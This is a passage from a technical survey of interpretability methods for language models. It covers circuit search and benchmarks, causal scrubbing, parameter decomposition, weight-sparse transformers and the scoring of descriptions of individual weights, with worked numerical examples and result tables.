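$$w\left(1-\frac{k}{3000}\right)-\lambda\,\max(0,\,f_{\text{target}}-f),$$

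where $k$ is the number of edges left, $w$ and $\lambda$ are constants, and $f$ is 1 if the circuit's output probabilities match the model's and 0 if they are no better than those of an empty circuit. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second penalises circuits that fall short of the target.

Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours, four variants each of the indirect-object, later-year and docstring tasks. The policy then found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training, with $f$ between 0.83 and 1.00. The table compares the methods on five behaviours, with $f$ in brackets. The policy had some extra training for the last two, which were not in the original training set.

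| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC model runs | EAP-IG edges | MechRL edges | MechRL model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Later year | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) | 2,422 |
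| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC usually finds the smallest circuit that works. EAP-IG takes by far the least compute, since choosing edges from its scores requires no further model runs, but its circuits are sometimes huge. MechRL is in between, though the table understates the compute it needs. The original training took about 600,000 model runs, and the extra training took about 40,000 more for each new behaviour. The new finding is that the skill of pruning carries over to new behaviours. Policies trained from scratch on those behaviours ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, even though they trained for more than twice as long as the extra training.

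Khadka had to leave out induction because a circuit that reproduces it in GPT-2 Small is so spread out that the starting set would have needed about 16,000 edges, half the graph.

### Causal scrubbing

The searches return a set of edges but don't show what information the edges carry. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests claims about that information. If an explanation implies that two inputs are interchangeable at some point in the network, swapping their activations there should not reduce performance. The method makes all the swaps the explanation permits at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

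If an induction head finds "ley" because the key there records the preceding token, "urs", then that key could be replaced with one from any other text in which the preceding token is "urs". Activations that are irrelevant under this explanation could be replaced with activations from any text.

When Chan and colleagues applied this to a two-layer attention-only model, the simple account of induction preserved only about a third of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions. A more detailed account, which let the matching depend on several recent tokens, preserved more than four fifths. The simple account describes a real mechanism, but the extra detail is needed to explain much of what these heads do on ordinary text.

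They also tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Their explanation was that it checks both that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The scrubbed network kept much of its performance, and it kept more once they described more precisely how the network represents the proportion of opening brackets.

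Causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full method is often impractical. An explanation can also pass the test and still be wrong, because errors in different parts of it can cancel out.

### How the test changes the score

The 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit measures faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several other ways. Wang and colleagues had defined it partly by its edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead raised the score considerably, to a median well over 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the score, and so did ablating every token position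 instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

The measured match between a circuit and the full model also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 7. Averaging first gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. Computing percentages first gives 200 and 78, which average 139 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so the circuit often doesn't match the model on a given sentence even though it does on average.

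The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network with a planted circuit, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because positions are the same in every prompt. ACDC and two other search methods had seemed to fail on this network, but only because researchers had searched with resampling and checked the results against the circuit for zero ablation. When the search and the check used the same ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

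Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built a benchmark that fixes these choices. Everyone uses the same tasks, the same pairs of prompts and the same kind of resampling, and the final test uses prompts that participants can't see. Faithfulness is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts, and the empty circuit has everything ablated. Instead of scoring one circuit, the benchmark measures $f$ at sizes from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards, so a method can't gain by choosing a convenient size.

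The benchmark also separates two goals that researchers had often confused. One score is the average of $f$ over all sizes, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the average distance between $f$ and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.43 on the first score for the best method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The circuits found by that method favour the right name far more strongly than the model does, so they describe the model poorly.

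On the second score, where 0 is best, random circuits got 0.75 on that task and EAP-IG got 0.03. EAP-IG was the best method overall. Patching each edge exactly did not always beat the gradient estimates. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and they note that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

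Later entries improved on some of these results. One team averaged the scores of several methods, and another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues report that discarding these edges was among the best approaches on most tasks, but it scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09.

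Using the same test makes methods comparable, but the results still depend on the test. Circuits found with resampling scored much better on MIB than those found with mean ablation, which Mueller and colleagues say is expected because the evaluation also uses resampling. They also acknowledge that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For example, if a random name replaces one of the two in the sentence, the circuit only has to prefer the right name to the random one, which is a different problem from producing the right name.

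## Splitting trained weights into separate components

Parameter decomposition splits all of a network's weights into a sum of simpler sets of weights, called components, with the aim that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Every circuit in the previous section explains a behaviour that researchers chose in advance, and its parts are units of the architecture, such as attention heads. Parameter decomposition requires neither a chosen behaviour nor those units. Researchers work out what each component does after the weights have been split.

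*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers. If one component contains the part of each weight that stores the fact, removing that component should change the output when the model uses the fact and not otherwise.

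### Three demands on the components

Braun and colleagues ask for components that

1. add up to the original weights,
2. are needed in as small a number as possible on each input, and
3. are individually simple, which means that they have low rank and involve few layers.

(They call the first demand faithfulness, but it concerns the weights themselves. A circuit can match a network's behaviour without matching its weights.)

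It is easy to meet some of these demands at the expense of the others. The whole network, taken as one component, adds up correctly and is the only component needed, but it isn't simple. Braun and colleagues balance the second and third demands by looking for the shortest description of the weights used on each input. With $C$ components in total, the description of an input $x$ has a length of

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\left(\log_2 C+\alpha\, r_c\right),$$

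where $r_c$ is the component's rank and $\alpha$ is a setting. Two rank-one components that always act together cost $2\log_2 C+2\alpha$, and merging them saves $\log_2 C$. If they act on different inputs, merging them adds $\alpha$ to the description of each input, so they should stay apart.

Training can't minimise this length directly, because ranks and counts change in jumps. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced, uses three losses instead. The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second is the difference between the original network's output and the output with only the top $k$ components active, ranked by a gradient-based estimate of how much each affects the output. The third is the sum of $|\lambda|^p$ over the singular values $\lambda$ of the active components, with $p$ between 0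 and 1. When $p$ is 0.5, one singular value of 1 gives a loss of 1, while two of 0.5 give 1.41, so minimising this loss favours low rank.

The method worked on toy networks but was hard to use. The user has to choose $k$, the number of active components, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Gradient estimates can also be wrong, as they were for attribution patching, and each component is as large as the entire network.

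### Random masks instead of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 paper by three of the same researchers, replaces the gradient estimates with random ablations. Training repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$. Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which singular value decomposition doesn't allow, so the pieces can match features in superposition.
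2. For each piece, compute $v_c\cdot a$, where $a$ is the vector entering the matrix. A tiny separate network turns this number into a predicted importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the piece by the mask $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
4. Run the network with the masked pieces and compare its output with the original network's.
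5. Adjust the pieces and the importance predictors to reduce
$$L_{\text{sum}}+\beta_1 L_{\text{all}}+\beta_2 L_{\text{layer}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

$L_{\text{sum}}$ measures how far the pieces are from adding up to the original weights. $L_{\text{all}}$ is the output error when every matrix is masked, and $L_{\text{layer}}$ is a less noisy version that masks one matrix at a time. The last term penalises importance, since otherwise the predictors could give every piece an importance of 1. There is no separate loss for simplicity because the pieces already have rank one. Pieces that belong to a larger component have to be grouped later.

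### A two-component example

Suppose that a layer has two inputs, only one of which is ever nonzero at a time. Here are two ways to split its weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\\-1&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits use rank-one pieces that sum exactly to the trained weights. For the input (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 0). Suppose the predictors give the first piece an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0, and the second piece's random mask is 0.4.

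| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Output of first piece | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output of second piece | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Output with the second piece masked | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.72 |

In the second split, the error disappears for every mask only if the second piece's importance rises to 1, and the penalty then applies in full to both pieces. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of importance, the lowest average total of error and penalty is about 0.10 for the first split and 0.19 for the second, so training tends toward the first.

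The preferred split into components depends on the data as well as the weights. If every input were a multiple of (3, 2) or (3, −2), the second split would need only one piece per input, while the first would need both of its pieces.

Random masks can expose a decomposition that splits one mechanism into several. Suppose the network uses a single weight of 2 on every input, and a decomposition splits it into 2, 2 and −2. The first piece could count as important on half of the inputs and the second on the other half. If the unimportant pieces were always removed completely, the output would still be right, and the network would appear to have two specialised mechanisms instead of one. Random masks can also leave unimportant pieces partly in place, and keeping the first piece, half of the second and none of the third gives a weight of 3 instead of 2.

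### Toy networks with known answers

The first tests used the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions, and a larger one that stores 40 features in ten dimensions. The expected components are the columns of the weight matrix, one per feature. Another test inserted an identity matrix, which passes on its input unchanged, to see whether the method would split it more finely than necessary. Other networks had to compute $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 inputs using only 50 neurons.

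| Network | Expected components | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | right directions, 11% too short | right directions, 1% too short |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 | right directions, 6.5% too short | right directions, 1% too long |
| 5 features, plus identity matrix | 5 + 2 | failed | found all 7 |
| 100 functions, MLP input matrix | 100 | 100 | 100 |
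| 100 functions, MLP output matrix | unclear | 100 | 50 that always act together |

The last row is the most informative, because the two methods disagree on it. Braun and colleagues reported one component per function in the output matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that the matrix is a single component of rank 50, and that the earlier method split it wrongly because of a poor choice of $k$. The newer decomposition reproduces the network's computations more cleanly. But the researchers admit that they originally didn't know which answer was right, so this matrix doesn't test the methods against a known answer. When they set $\beta_3$ too high, the stochastic method also split the matrix into roughly one piece per function. They could tell the setting was too high because it increased the output error and lowered importances that should have been close to 1.

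The stochastic method could also handle a version with the neurons spread over three layers, which the older method could not. However, the results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed. The decompositions took much more training than the networks did. The five-feature network trained on about 10 million examples, and its decomposition used 164 million.

### A small language model

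Researchers next decomposed transformers. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, earlier work had found induction heads by decomposing a transformer trained on a toy induction task, and had applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 Small. The 2026 paper decomposes all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding.

Its main change is to add adversarial masks. An optimiser chooses these masks to do as much damage as possible while leaving the important pieces alone. Random masks can miss errors because the errors cancel out. For example, if there are 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces, half of which each raise a logit by 0.01 and half of which each lower it by 0.01, random masks typically change the logit by about 0.1. An adversary that removes only the 500 positive pieces lowers it by 5.

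The method also penalises pieces for being important too often. In some earlier decompositions, a single piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The new penalty multiplies a piece's importance by the logarithm of how often it is important. A piece needed on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of $1000\log_2 1001\approx 9{,}970$, while two pieces needed on 500 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting the piece in two lowers the penalty.

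The researchers started with 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 matrices, and 9,972 of those pieces remained in use. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at a given token. The table shows how well different selections of pieces predict text. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
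|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With about 200 pieces per token, the language model still works, but it predicts no better than the original did an eighth of the way through training. For comparison, the paper cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that scored 10 per cent on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though scores may not be comparable between models of such different sizes.

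The decomposition also did better than transcoders at predicting text with a given number of active parts, when each method used its standard training loss. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they had not trained on. A clearer difference is in how the methods respond to size. Larger transcoders use almost all their extra features, while the decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times the standard number available. (These runs counted a piece as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens.)

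### Attention and circuits made of pieces

Because the pieces of the query and key matrices usually span several heads, they can describe attention that no single head performs alone. If a head's query pieces read directions $v_c$ and write $u_c$, and its key pieces read $v'_d$ and write $u'_d$, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$\sum_{c,d}(x_i\cdot v_c)\,(u_c\cdot u'_d)\,(v'_d\cdot x_j),$$

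leaving out the adjustment for position. Each term belongs to one pair of pieces.

In the model's second layer, one such pair produces most of the attention to recent tokens. Its query piece is important on 97 per cent of tokens, and removing that piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key piece for "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there", so the layer can detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

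The researchers then traced how the model continues "The princess lost", where it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search that removed all the unimportant pieces together found that six were enough, and these gave "her" a probability of 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six were not enough when the remaining pieces were masked adversarially, which reduced the probability to below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such masks kept 150 pieces, and the probability under adversarial masking was then 0.443.

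This result casts doubt on many of the small circuits that other methods find, since those methods also test a circuit by removing everything else at once. The model may need fewer than 150 pieces in normal use, because an adversary can exploit combinations that would never otherwise occur. Even the larger graph shows only how strongly the pieces influence one another on this prompt, which isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

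Editing the weights is a more practical test. The researchers found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional fine-tuning method had fewer side effects than the edit when trained on 947 examples. With ten examples, it did better than the edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. The researchers chose this task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such edits would work. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports that training improved when the author restricted it to a single piece labelled only as German.

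### Settings, uniqueness and cost

The most obvious weakness of the attribution-based method was its sensitivity to settings. Braun and colleagues often had to search extensively for working settings, and results on the network with five features were especially sensitive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* removes $k$ and the simplicity loss to address this, and argues that the remaining penalty on importance is much less sensitive to how it is set. But the language-model version has five loss terms to balance, and its developers say they aren't confident that any of them is the best choice.

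The shortest description may not pick out mechanisms that the network really has. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) calls parameter decompositions "otherwise nonunique" and adds a constraint that ties each component to features in the activations that it reads or writes. The earlier methods' developers reply that their three demands, together with the masks, rule out most arbitrary decompositions, and that any combination of their components is a valid set of weights for the original architecture, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the network with something of a different form. These are good reasons to prefer parameter decomposition to a dictionary, but they don't establish that only one decomposition meets the demands.

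*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes much of this. It calls components that meet all the requirements strong candidates for a network's mechanisms, provided one accepts that networks outside toy settings have mechanisms. It also says that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is.

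The language-model decomposition doesn't fully meet the demands either. The KL divergence between its output and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers think they can improve on this, but they don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from pieces that are irrelevant in practice. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations and edits that people want to make. That is sensible for editing, but less reassuring for anyone who wants to show that a model lacks some behaviour, since rare combinations of pieces might matter.

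How to group the pieces into full components is also unsettled. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner found that a simple record of which pieces are important together recovered the known groups in toy networks better than a measure based on output gradients, the opposite of the expected result. The grouping method used for the language model counts only pieces that are important at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction, whose query and key pieces act at different positions.

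The first method would have required about 280 billion numbers for 10,000 components of this language model. The 38,912 rank-one pieces now take between 60 and 150 million, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices they describe. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao and colleagues have since applied their variant to Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They make training easier by measuring the reconstruction error at the matrix under study, and report recovering mechanisms behind the indirect-object circuit.

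## Training transformers in which most weights are zero

Parameter decomposition looks for a better way to divide up the weights of a trained network, but it is also possible to train a network that has far fewer weights to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are exactly zero. Each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary language model, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The sparsity is meant to discourage superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many weights.

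### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by other language models. After every update, the training procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, including the embedding. A weight set to zero still receives the next update, so it can become nonzero again if that update makes it large enough to keep. Training starts by keeping all the weights and steadily reduces the fraction kept, usually over the first half of the run.

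The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points. One matrix, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 entries, is exempt from sparsity. It adds a score for each possible next token given the current one, as the direct path does in a one-layer model, so the sparse weights don't have to store these scores.

Sparse autoencoders produce features that are rarely active, but the weights between those features can still be dense and full of interference. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that the big advantage of zeroing weights is certainty that the connections are few and free of interference. The claim about interference is too strong for the models trained so far, because in the harder circuits Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several nodes that also do other things.

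### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model has around a million or more non-zero weights, so the team isolates the part that performs one task. They define a node as a single neuron, a single attention channel (one entry of a head's query, key or value vector), or a read from or write to a single channel (dimension) of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. ACDC's nodes, by comparison, are whole heads and MLP layers.

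Each node $i$ has a trainable number $\tau_i$, and the pruned model replaces the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. Removing a node is therefore mean ablation, and a removed node stays removed at every token of every prompt. The weights don't change. Only the numbers $\tau_i$ do, to reduce

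$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of a node. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the procedure borrows the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible completions, and usually pruned to a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion. An automatic search tries 256 combinations of pruning settings for each model and task. The last step of pruning rescales the model's logits, though the team isn't sure this is justified.

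### How the model closes a string

Python allows single or double quotation marks around a string, but the two ends must match. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")` and not `')`. The tokeniser treats a bracket and its quotation mark as one token. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The embedding of `('` writes to residual channel 205, and the embedding of `("` writes to channel 207.
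2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and neuron 863 reads channel 207, so each neuron responds to one kind of mark. These are two of the edges.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460, which takes four edges. Channel 985 is positive for either mark, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
4. In attention layer 10, head 82 reads channel 985 into its key and channel 460 into its value, using one channel and one edge for each.
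5. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. It matches the large key at the opening mark, so the head attends there and copies the value.
6. The last edge writes this value to residual channel 83. The unembedding turns a positive value into a high logit for `")` and a negative one into a high logit for `')`.

The softmax makes step 5 work even when the string is long. If the opening mark has a score of 8 and each of 50 other tokens has a score of 0, the mark still receives 98 per cent of the attention.

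The team spent about a day on each circuit they explained by hand, removing useless nodes that the pruning had left and checking their descriptions with activation patching. Describing the query as constant is a slight simplification, because fixing it at one value for all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task. Channel 83 keeps its meaning on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this channel as a clean example, and not every node in the circuit is as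 clean.

### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a list should end with `]` or, if it is nested in another, with `]]`. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to detect open brackets. The query of the head that uses this value is close to zero, so the head attends equally to every token and outputs the average of the detector over the text so far. A head in layer 4 then uses this average as its query. It attends to the text only if the average is high enough, and otherwise attends to a fixed "sink" that contributes nothing, so its output is positive only in nested lists.

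Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because two among 20 tokens give the same average, 0.1, as one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that it would treat a very long nested list as flat because the extra tokens dilute the average. Both predictions were correct. The long lists caused the same mistake in the full, unpruned model and in dense models of similar capability. These results are among the best evidence for any of the circuits because they test the explanation on the whole model and on inputs that the pruning never used.

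The description is less complete than the one for strings. To get it, the team removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so finding this circuit without the task would be difficult.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. A later head matches the name and copies the type to where the model uses it. The steps are much the same as in an induction head.

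### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, so that smaller circuits in the sparse model couldn't be explained by it being a worse model. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

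Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since the same number of weights can be placed in more positions, with fewer per neuron. The models in this comparison have between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights. The team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions while keeping the circuits readable.

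Setting weights to zero may not be enough to simplify a network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from vision transformers that had already been trained. Among circuits that reproduced their models equally well, those in four pruned models were slightly larger than the dense model's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because these were image models with much milder sparsity, but it suggests that a network has to learn under the sparsity constraint to benefit from it.

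A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits suited to scattered non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but never close it, and they don't expect anyone to train a sparse frontier model. They aim to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3.

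### Bridges to an existing dense model

A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one if the two are connected. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers, connecting them with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back.

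Part of the training makes these translations accurate. Another part runs the first few layers in one model, uses a bridge to switch to the other model for the remaining layers, and trains the final output to match the dense model's original output. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, so training covers only runs that switch once.

Researchers can then edit the dense model through a single channel of the sparse one. If the channel's activation at token $t$ is $a_t$ on the actual prompt and $a'_t$ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model's activations is

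$$s\,(a'_t-a_t)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. The team tried this on four-layer models with a channel that distinguishes the two quotation marks. Inside a double-quoted string, the edit steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True` and end the line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

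These preliminary results show that the dense model has and uses a direction that represents the kind of quotation mark, but it could compute that direction quite differently from the sparse model.

### Whether the pruned circuits are the model's own

Earlier researchers had found that a network with random weights can do well on image tasks if its mask is well chosen. A mask trained for a task might therefore build a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori's February 2026 post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tested this possibility on two-layer models trained on simple stories.

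The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of the indirect-object task. For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models did, and by less. The circuits also looked interpretable. But four tests suggested that they often differ from what the model does:

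- **A nonsense task.** Drori pruned a model to continue sentences with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, though the real pronoun task needed only about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended to all tokens equally. It still worked because the remaining value channels were nearly silent except on names.
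- **Changed roles.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full one. Another detected questions only after pruning.
- **New inputs.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names differ in gender, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works equally well. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 77 successful pruning runs with different random seeds, many produced circuits that gave it a probability near zero.

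Layer normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and its component towards the right answer is 2, a share of 0.2 after normalisation. If pruning cuts that component to 0.2 and the length of the whole stream to 0.5, the share rises to 0.4, so the circuit can appear more confident despite losing nine tenths of the signal. When Drori fixed the normalisation scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from one model then generalised better to same-gender sentences, but circuits from a smaller model generalised worse.

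Drori concludes that the pruning is flawed, but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with a larger circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter had generally found the opposite, that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed roles "very crisp". A developer of parameter decomposition replied that pruning had caused similar problems in that work, and recommended adversarial masks to fix them.

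Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass causal scrubbing in full. They checked circuits by deleting them from the model, which shows that the model uses those nodes but can't reveal a missing attention pattern or a node with a different job. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. The 16-fold difference in size is more open to doubt because it depends on pruned circuits for 20 tasks, only three of which the team examined by hand. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes a test of faithfulness.

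### Describing single weights

One way to avoid the problems of pruning is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, and asked whether a short description can capture when a weight matters across the training text.

For each weight, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was shown the passages where setting that weight to zero most changed the transformer's predictions. It then wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, each of which takes a token and its neighbours and returns true or false. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function returns true if the token is "import" or "from".

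To score a function, they switched the weight on only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only at the true positions leaves an increase of 0.0001, that recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If keeping it only at the false positions leaves an increase of 0.0009, that recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. A weight passes if its function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

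Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled non-zero MLP weights from OpenAI's sparse model, from a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained, and from the dense model Pythia-70m. The last column of the table counts only weights whose average score on ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
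| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. Dense models have hardly any weights with effects that large, which makes their weights harder to describe by this method. However, the sparse models also did better when weights with effects of similar size were compared.

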